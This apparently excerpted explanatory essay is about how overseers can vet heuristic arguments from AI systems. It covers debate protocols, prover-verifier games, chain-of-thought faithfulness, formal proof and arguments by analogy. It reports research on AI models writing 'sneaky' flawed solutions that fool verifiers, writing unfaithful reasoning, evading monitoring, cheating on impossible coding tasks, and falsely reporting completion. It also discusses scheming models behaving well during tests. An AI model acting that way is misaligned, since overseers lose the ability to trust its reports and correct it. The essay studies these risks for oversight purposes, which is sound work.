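Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime, picks a number X, and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. If the honest debater challenges one at random, the dishonest debater can divide that range in the same way, and the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor.

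The judge cannot simply rule against a debater who fails to find a flaw, or against one who offers a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who examines 20 steps at random has a 98 per cent chance of seeing only correct ones. The judge would also see only correct steps in a sound argument of the same length. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is very probably right, and the other says that it has a mistake somewhere.

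Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate. A judge could learn that mistakes in the proof behind the quick test are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that none exists. They were more worried by their physics questions, which included problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions that a judge could not distinguish from an honest argument.

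### Why correct heuristic arguments lose too

The honest debaters' arguments about physics were also long. Barnes and Christiano show two that already have around 30 steps each, though less than half of each is written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 60 steps, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 55 per cent.

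According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Their confidence may come from long experience with a concept, which they would have to replace with many small steps for the layperson. An honest debater may therefore present an argument that differs from the reasoning that produced the answer, so a judge can't treat that difference as a sign of dishonesty.

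The same problem can arise when an AI reasons compactly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's short computation may have a human-checkable version that is too long for the AI to write out. For example, if the human-checkable version needs the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

Parisi would have had a different difficulty in a debate in 1979, because his opponent could have located the weak step at once. He would have deserved to lose a debate about whether the derivation was valid, but if the question was whether the formula was right, he could have pointed out that the entropy was no longer negative and that the energy agreed with the 1978 simulation. Those were good reasons to think the formula was at least nearly right, although they weren't steps in the derivation and the simulation was too imprecise to show that the formula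 was exact. A debate about a heuristic argument should therefore be about how well the evidence supports the conclusion, since a judge who only looks for an invalid step will always find one.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The 2023 work by Brown-Cohen and two colleagues avoided hidden flaws by making debaters write out the whole argument at a level that a person can judge. That gives up much of what debate was meant to save. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed what the honest opponent has to do:

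1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her case into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice divides that subclaim in turn, and they repeat the process. In each round she gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
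5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose that Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent. He can still reject the main claim, because he knows that one of the ten is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten when it is true and loses 0.9 in the other. On average, she gains nothing from a flaw that she cannot locate herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

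But a dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each one 90 per cent and insist that one must be false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim. If he does this for three rounds, the error shrinks to 0.001, and Alice has little to gain by exposing it.

The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. In the example with ten subclaims, a 10 per cent chance of error in each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 10.

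Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a more stable argument. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The majority would disappear only if 50 of the 200 favourable studies turned out the other way. If those 50 could be any of the 200, that is a 25 per cent doubt about each, so ρ is 4.

A smaller ρ greatly reduces the number of debates needed for training. With three rounds, and ignoring constant factors, developers would need about 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful training signal if ρ is 4, and about 1,000 if it is 10. In the ten-subclaim example, three rounds lead to 1,000 small claims, so debate with a ρ of 10 would be no better than checking one of them at random.

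If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct, because a false argument can look exactly the same. A mathematical proof is clearly unstable, since one bad step can ruin it. Parisi's derivation of his formula was also a chain of steps with this weakness. Many separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion would be more stable, because the conclusion could still be supported without a few of them.

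The guarantee also covers only average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular question. It assumes that the honest prover can answer every subclaim. Each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The result is about idealised players, and whether training real language models this way would work is still an open question.

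The theorem also needed a correction. The first version's definition of stability made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists all three as authors.

### Training an AI to write checkable solutions

Another approach trains the AI to produce arguments that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

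OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment that first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

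Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. The verifier, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role, for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick stopped working.

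In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 36. A later one makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly and gets 75. A reader who checks only the multiplication would miss the later solution's mistake.

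Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and much more often correct. But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent from training for correctness alone.

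People also seemed to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although that evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and people found the solutions hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this.

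Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by separating the two jobs. They trained a "solver" only to get the right answer, and then trained a "translator" to turn its work into a checkable solution with the same answer. These were much smaller models than OpenAI's:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

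The translator lost almost no accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found its solutions easier to judge. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to work out the problem before writing its solution.

A translator can help only if a clear justification exists, as it always does in school arithmetic. Rewriting Parisi's derivation in 1979 could not have made it convincing, because nobody had found the missing mathematics.

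### Does the written reasoning show how the AI got its answer?

A translated solution can be easy to follow and still have little to do with how the solver worked. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, which it did in 99.8 per cent of test cases, but it can reach that answer another way. An overseer weighing a heuristic argument therefore still needs evidence of how the AI found it.

The best available evidence about this is often the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking aloud, which often gives some insight into the person's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which the text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

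| How the text can mislead | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification afterwards | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the extra text to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove parts of the text, and see whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader would miss | Rephrase the text, and see whether the model does worse |

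Experiments give reason to doubt that a model's answers always depend on its written reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes 2025 work by Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text and found that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps in several openly available models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

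Contradictory answers are another sign. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, justifying each answer differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats this as evidence of unfaithfulness. It found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that a model can score well on faithfulness tests and still leave important factors out of its reasoning.

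These results may not apply to the strongest models, since findings from small open models do not always carry over, as the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the leading companies do not publish their models' raw reasoning. For its celebrated geometry proof of May 2026, OpenAI released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, not the chain of thought that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said people could read. Such a summary may explain the mathematics well, as Polya's "likely story" of a discovery could, but a reader cannot tell from it what the model left out.

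The companies' own reports suggest that the reasoning of some newer models is becoming less informative. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning helps overseers less in spotting bad behaviour. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, though still legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

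OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely overall than an earlier model to break safety restrictions.

The text still has some value. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, call readable reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, if it had been running. Schwartz also found signs in Claude's writing that it had invented a check.

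Reading an AI's reasoning is most useful when it reveals a problem. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of which it fitted to a value it already knew, and its written reasoning shows this for 12 of those 20. An overseer who discards the 12 is left with 88 answers, of which 8 were fitted. That is about 9 per cent, much lower than the original 20 per cent, but clean-looking reasoning still doesn't show that an answer wasn't fitted.

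Requiring legible reasoning can also make the reasoning less faithful. If developers penalise a model for writing about a shortcut, it may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Kirchner and colleagues raise a similar concern about training the chain of thought itself to be readable. They suggest having a second model write the explanation instead. An overseer could then judge the argument from the explanation and check the original reasoning for signs of how the AI found it.

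### Formal proof where the claim allows it

With a formal proof, the overseer has to understand only the statement, not the argument. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends overseeing AI this way, but warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is "worse than no proof at all".

This removes the conflict between accuracy and legibility, because an AI can write a proof of millions of lines in any style. But overseers must still wait for a proof to be found. Physicists could have stated Parisi's formula precisely in 1979, but nobody could have proved it then. AI systems may now shorten that wait for some claims. A heuristic estimator could in principle assess arguments that fall short of proof, but nobody has built one that is good enough.

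Many claims that matter to an overseer are also hard to state formally. Even if most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed in mathematics, as Miranda thinks, a formal definition of "this system will stay honest" might be so long and debatable that checking it would be as hard as following an ordinary argument. The nine-line statement about the zeta function was manageable because mathematicians already agreed on what its terms meant.

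Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of a case and use prover-estimator debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. Lean can handle long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold, while debate works better when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion.

Schwartz's calculation shows why the second part would still need care. Lean could have checked the algebra that followed from Claude's factorization formula, but correct algebra would have passed even though the formula was wrong. Someone would still have had to check whether the formula, which came from one physical system, applied to another.

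## When an argument by analogy deserves weight

Deciding whether a formula from one physical system applies to another means judging an analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated acceptable rules for valid inference by analogy. But philosophers and mathematicians have proposed tests that help separate good analogies from bad ones.

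### What makes an analogy good evidence

In the second volume of his 1954 work, Polya described patterns of plausible inference. In the basic pattern, a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true. It gains more credibility if the consequence would otherwise have been surprising, as with the eighteen decimals that supported Euler's sum, or if it differs greatly from the consequences already checked. In the pattern for analogy, a conjecture becomes more credible when a similar conjecture turns out to be true. Polya thought that reasonable people should agree on whether credibility rises or falls, but that the amount depends on each person's experience.

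Polya's pattern doesn't specify what counts as similar. John Stuart Mill suggested counting shared properties, so that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90 per cent chance that they share another. But the count depends on which properties the person making the argument lists and how they divide them up. Some similarities are irrelevant too. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same formal rules as "is the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

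In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed comparing the familiar case and the new one in a table of shared features, differences, and features whose status in the new case is unknown. She required that the cases share observable features, that those features be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the familiar case, and that the new case not be known to lack anything essential. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets may support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Reid did not show that these features produce life on Earth, so his argument fails the causal condition.

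Hesse's conditions would rule out every analogy in mathematics, because mathematical objects can't be observed and don't cause anything. Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows connections other than causal ones, including proofs. It requires a clear reason why the conclusion holds in the familiar case, and no known obstacle to the same reason applying in the new one.

Bartha's account fits the analogy between rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume.

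1. Find the reason in the familiar case. The sides a and b have a fixed sum, and the area is their product. Since ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)², the product is largest when a and b are equal.
2. Pick out what the reason uses, which is a fixed sum and a product to maximise.
3. Look for these in the new case. The face areas ab, bc and ca have a fixed sum, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume.

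The same reason applies, because three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal. We can use the same procedure to find the weak point in Euler's derivation, which is that the sine might have had an extra factor such as e^(−x²). Nobody in 1735 knew of such a factor, so Euler's analogy would have passed Bartha's test.

If an argument by analogy passes the test, that means only that its conclusion is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in a laboratory. Metal points attracted the fluid, so Franklin suggested that points would attract lightning too, and added, "Let the experiment be made."

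Physics poses a harder problem for these tests. The philosopher Mark Steiner pointed out that some successful analogies in early twentieth-century physics, such as Erwin Schrödinger's guess at a relativistic wave equation, rested on mathematical resemblance with no known physical basis. Michael Liston replied that physicists may keep using such analogies because they have worked before. But relying on that record requires knowing which past analogies resemble the new one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has a satisfactory account of what the successful ones have in common.

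### Predictions and metaphors

People can use some comparisons to make predictions, while others only redescribe their subject. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives examples of both: people often reason about electric current by thinking of water in a pipe, and they use metaphors such as "time is a commodity" to communicate and persuade.

Comparing electric current to water leads to predictions that measurements can contradict, unlike the metaphor "time is a commodity". Doubling the voltage doubles the current through a wire, just as doubling the pressure doubles a smooth flow through a pipe. But doubling the width multiplies the flow through the pipe by 16 and the current through the wire by only 4, so someone who measures both can find where the analogy fails.

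An AI might write that a monitoring system works like an immune system. An overseer can test this analogy only if the AI adds a prediction, for example that the monitor will detect an attack faster the second time it occurs.

A prediction can also succeed by coincidence. In the nineteenth century some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and looked for harmonics in the light that atoms emit. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney noticed that three of hydrogen's four main visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, which fits three harmonics of a single low note. The remaining line falls at 30.24 on the same scale, which is not a harmonic. Quantum theory later explained the lines completely differently, so an argument based only on the three matching lines would have been wrong despite its impressive precision.

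### The cases side by side

| Argument | What it carried over | External check | Precise number? | Time to vetting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's sum, 1735 | A rule about factors, from polynomials to the sine | Decimals from a separate calculation | Yes | 8 years | Right |
| Cramér's model, 1936 | Independence, from random draws to primes | Counts of primes | Yes | 49 years | Wrong for short stretches |
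| First spin-glass solution, 1975 | Equal overlaps, from simpler problems | Sign of the entropy, then a simulation | Yes | 3 years | Wrong at low temperature |
| Random-field magnet, 1976 | Behaviour of an ordinary magnet in two fewer dimensions | Experiments, which settled nothing | Yes | 8 years | Wrong in three dimensions |
| Parisi's formula, 1979 | A formula for whole numbers of copies, to zero copies | Sign of the entropy and a simulation | Yes | Over 20 years | Right |
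| Branched polymers, 1981 | An exponent from a problem in two fewer dimensions | Computer counts of small polymers | Yes | 22 years | Right |
| Curves on a quintic, 1991 | An integral, from the mirror space to the quintic | A separate count of cubics | Yes | 1 year for cubics, up to 7 for all degrees | Right |
| Claude's C-parameter formula, 2025 | Part of a formula, from another physical system | Standard cross-checks | Yes | Under 2 weeks | Wrong, then corrected |
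| GPT-5's criterion, 2025 | A condition on ordinary quantum theories, to nonlinear ones | Theories with known verdicts | No | Under a year | Wrong |
| GPT-5.2's gluon formula, 2026 | A pattern in up to six gluons, to any number | A recursion | Yes | Before release | Right |

All five correct arguments gave precise numbers, but so did four of the five wrong ones. Precision is useful mainly because it lets a check expose an error, as checking the entropy did for the first spin-glass solution. The random-field prediction was just as precise, but no experiment could test it.

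Vetting seems to have been much quicker for the AI arguments. This is partly a selection effect, because a 2025 argument that takes twenty years to vet could not yet have an outcome in the table.

Bartha's test would have worked well on GPT-5's criterion. A reviewer applying it would ask why the condition rules out faster-than-light signals in ordinary theories, and whether that reason still holds in nonlinear ones. Gisin and Polchinski had shown decades earlier that it does not. The test could not have helped with Claude's formula until Schwartz discovered that Claude had borrowed it.

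The test would have given the wrong verdict on the random-field magnet in 1979, because the crucial difference, that the equation could have several solutions, was not yet widely understood. Parisi's spin-glass formula was right but would have failed the test, since groups of half a copy look fatally different from groups of whole copies. The prediction for branched polymers was also right but would have looked bad after the magnet result of 1984.

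### Many weak arguments or one long one

An overseer usually has evidence besides the analogy and must decide how to combine the two. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two approaches. Sequence thinking means following a single chain of steps to its conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering several separate perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain one can count, however dramatic its conclusion.

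The essay's example of a chain is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the preservation of bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. The case has ten steps, and Hanson gives each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all ten hold is about 11 per cent. If the probability of one step were actually 1 in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 1 in 750,000. A step that Hanson forgot to list could lower the chance just as much.

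Separate arguments are less fragile. Suppose six independent arguments each double the odds in favour of a conclusion. Together they raise even odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If one of the six turns out to be worthless, the odds are still 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

That calculation fails if the arguments share a weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that produces ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). All ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper independently doubled the odds that the successor is not scheming, ten would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming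 is about 10 per cent, a hundred times higher.

Checking the papers in pairs might not reveal such a link. For example, if you toss two coins, you can record how each one lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. An overseer could instead rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

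One-sided selection can make arguments by analogy misleading, just as it can mislead a heuristic estimator. Six arguments from an AI for a claim mean little unless the overseer knows how hard the AI looked for arguments against it.

GiveWell claims only that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not that it settles what is true. It prefers chains of reasoning for discussion and for finding new ideas, because they make assumptions visible and allow surprising conclusions. The spin-glass and magnet cases fit this division fairly well. Parisi reached his formula through a chain of steps, but separate checks made it credible. For the random-field magnet, someone who also gave weight to the droplet argument would have stayed undecided, which was reasonable before Imbrie's proof. A formal proof is the main exception, because a computer checks the whole chain.

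### How an AI differs from a physicist as a source

Readers often judge an argument partly by who made it. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other experts reviewed it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi because Bob could hardly have invented anything so consistent. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

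Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. The most important is that developers train AIs on people's approval, which tends to remove the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and reviewers can spot 50 of them. Training removes 45 of those 50 and 5 of the others. Reviewers now find 5 errors instead of 50 and may conclude that the work is ten times better, although the number of errors they miss has only fallen from 50 to 45.

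AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An AI might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the AI taking it. Copies of a model share weights and training data, so they are likely to share errors. AIs can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

A run of false claims would damage a physicist's reputation and career, but a model has no career to protect, and its developer may replace it within months, before anyone has learned how far to trust it. Even for people, reputation is an imperfect guide, as Severi's late papers showed, and personal stakes can distort judgement. Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic after writing the essay, acknowledges that owning shares in an AI company can bias someone who evaluates its safety.

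Bowkis and colleagues mostly argue that these differences should be expected, and they did not measure how often AI and human errors escape review. They do cite company tests on two models that have since been replaced. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks 29 per cent of the time. Because the tasks were impossible, these rates do not show how often the models misbehaved in ordinary work.

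An AI also has an advantage over a human source, because an overseer can test it repeatedly. Nobody could have given Parisi a hundred unfamiliar problems with known answers before deciding whether to believe his formula. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. An overseer could also give an AI 100 derivations, half of them with planted errors. If it approves 45 of the 50 sound ones and 15 of the 50 flawed ones, its approval triples the odds that a similar derivation is sound.

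It is hard to know which cases count as similar. Carlsmith describes training an AI on physics problems of difficulty level 1 and testing it on level 2 to estimate how it will do on level 3, which people cannot mark. That estimate is an argument by analogy, and it could be wrong if the AI has learned to avoid only the mistakes that people can catch. Carlsmith accepts that such tests also fail if the AI is scheming and deliberately behaves well during them.

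### Claims with neither proof nor experiment

Overseers have no direct way to test some claims. Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" if neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to settle it by the time someone has to judge it. Much of philosophy and long-range forecasting is conceptual in this sense, and so are parts of AI alignment, such as identifying new ways an AI could become dangerous or deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe to use. Einstein's theory of relativity required deep conceptual thought but doesn't meet this definition, because physicists could test its predictions.

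People have a poor record of settling such questions, and Carlsmith points to persistent disagreement in philosophy and politics. He proposes automating experimental alignment research first, because people are better at judging it, and then using it to improve methods for judging the rest. Researchers could, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts won't require major untestable advances. But he assumes that safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual work. A later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, repeats that success at alignment may require a lot of such work.

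In a LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one critic argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The critic had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain brain chemicals, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers, so someone has to realise that one experiment may be measuring something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that people can test this explanation once an AI suggests it.

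The critic answered that this works only for suggestions the AI makes. A person can usually check the AI's report that an argument is missing something, but there is no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith responded that the same problem affects AI research in other fields, where companies have strong reasons to solve it. That is some comfort, but a company whose product fails can usually try again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no such safe feedback, since people might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after releasing a dangerous system.

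Testing a safety method on weaker AIs still relies on analogy, because the result must then be applied to a stronger AI. Physicists face a similar problem with black holes, which they cannot visit, so they have built laboratory systems that obey similar equations. The philosophers Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg argue that, under certain assumptions, observing radiation from such a system would support the prediction that black holes radiate. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody knows whether the equations behind the prediction describe real black holes. Likewise, a method's success with a weaker AI supports a claim about a stronger one only if the explanation for that success applies to both.

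An overseer can still ask for the details that Bartha's test requires. If an AI argues that a much stronger system will accept correction because present systems do, it should explain why present systems accept correction and give evidence for that explanation. If they accept it because they cannot resist successfully, the argument fails for a system that could. If they learned to accept it in training, researchers can alter the training and see whether the behaviour changes.

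Some conceptual arguments later become testable. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on once purely theoretical ideas about AIs deceiving their trainers. When an argument makes no predictions that people can safely test, its analogies may justify further research, but they are a poor basis for releasing a system that nobody could shut down if the argument were wrong.
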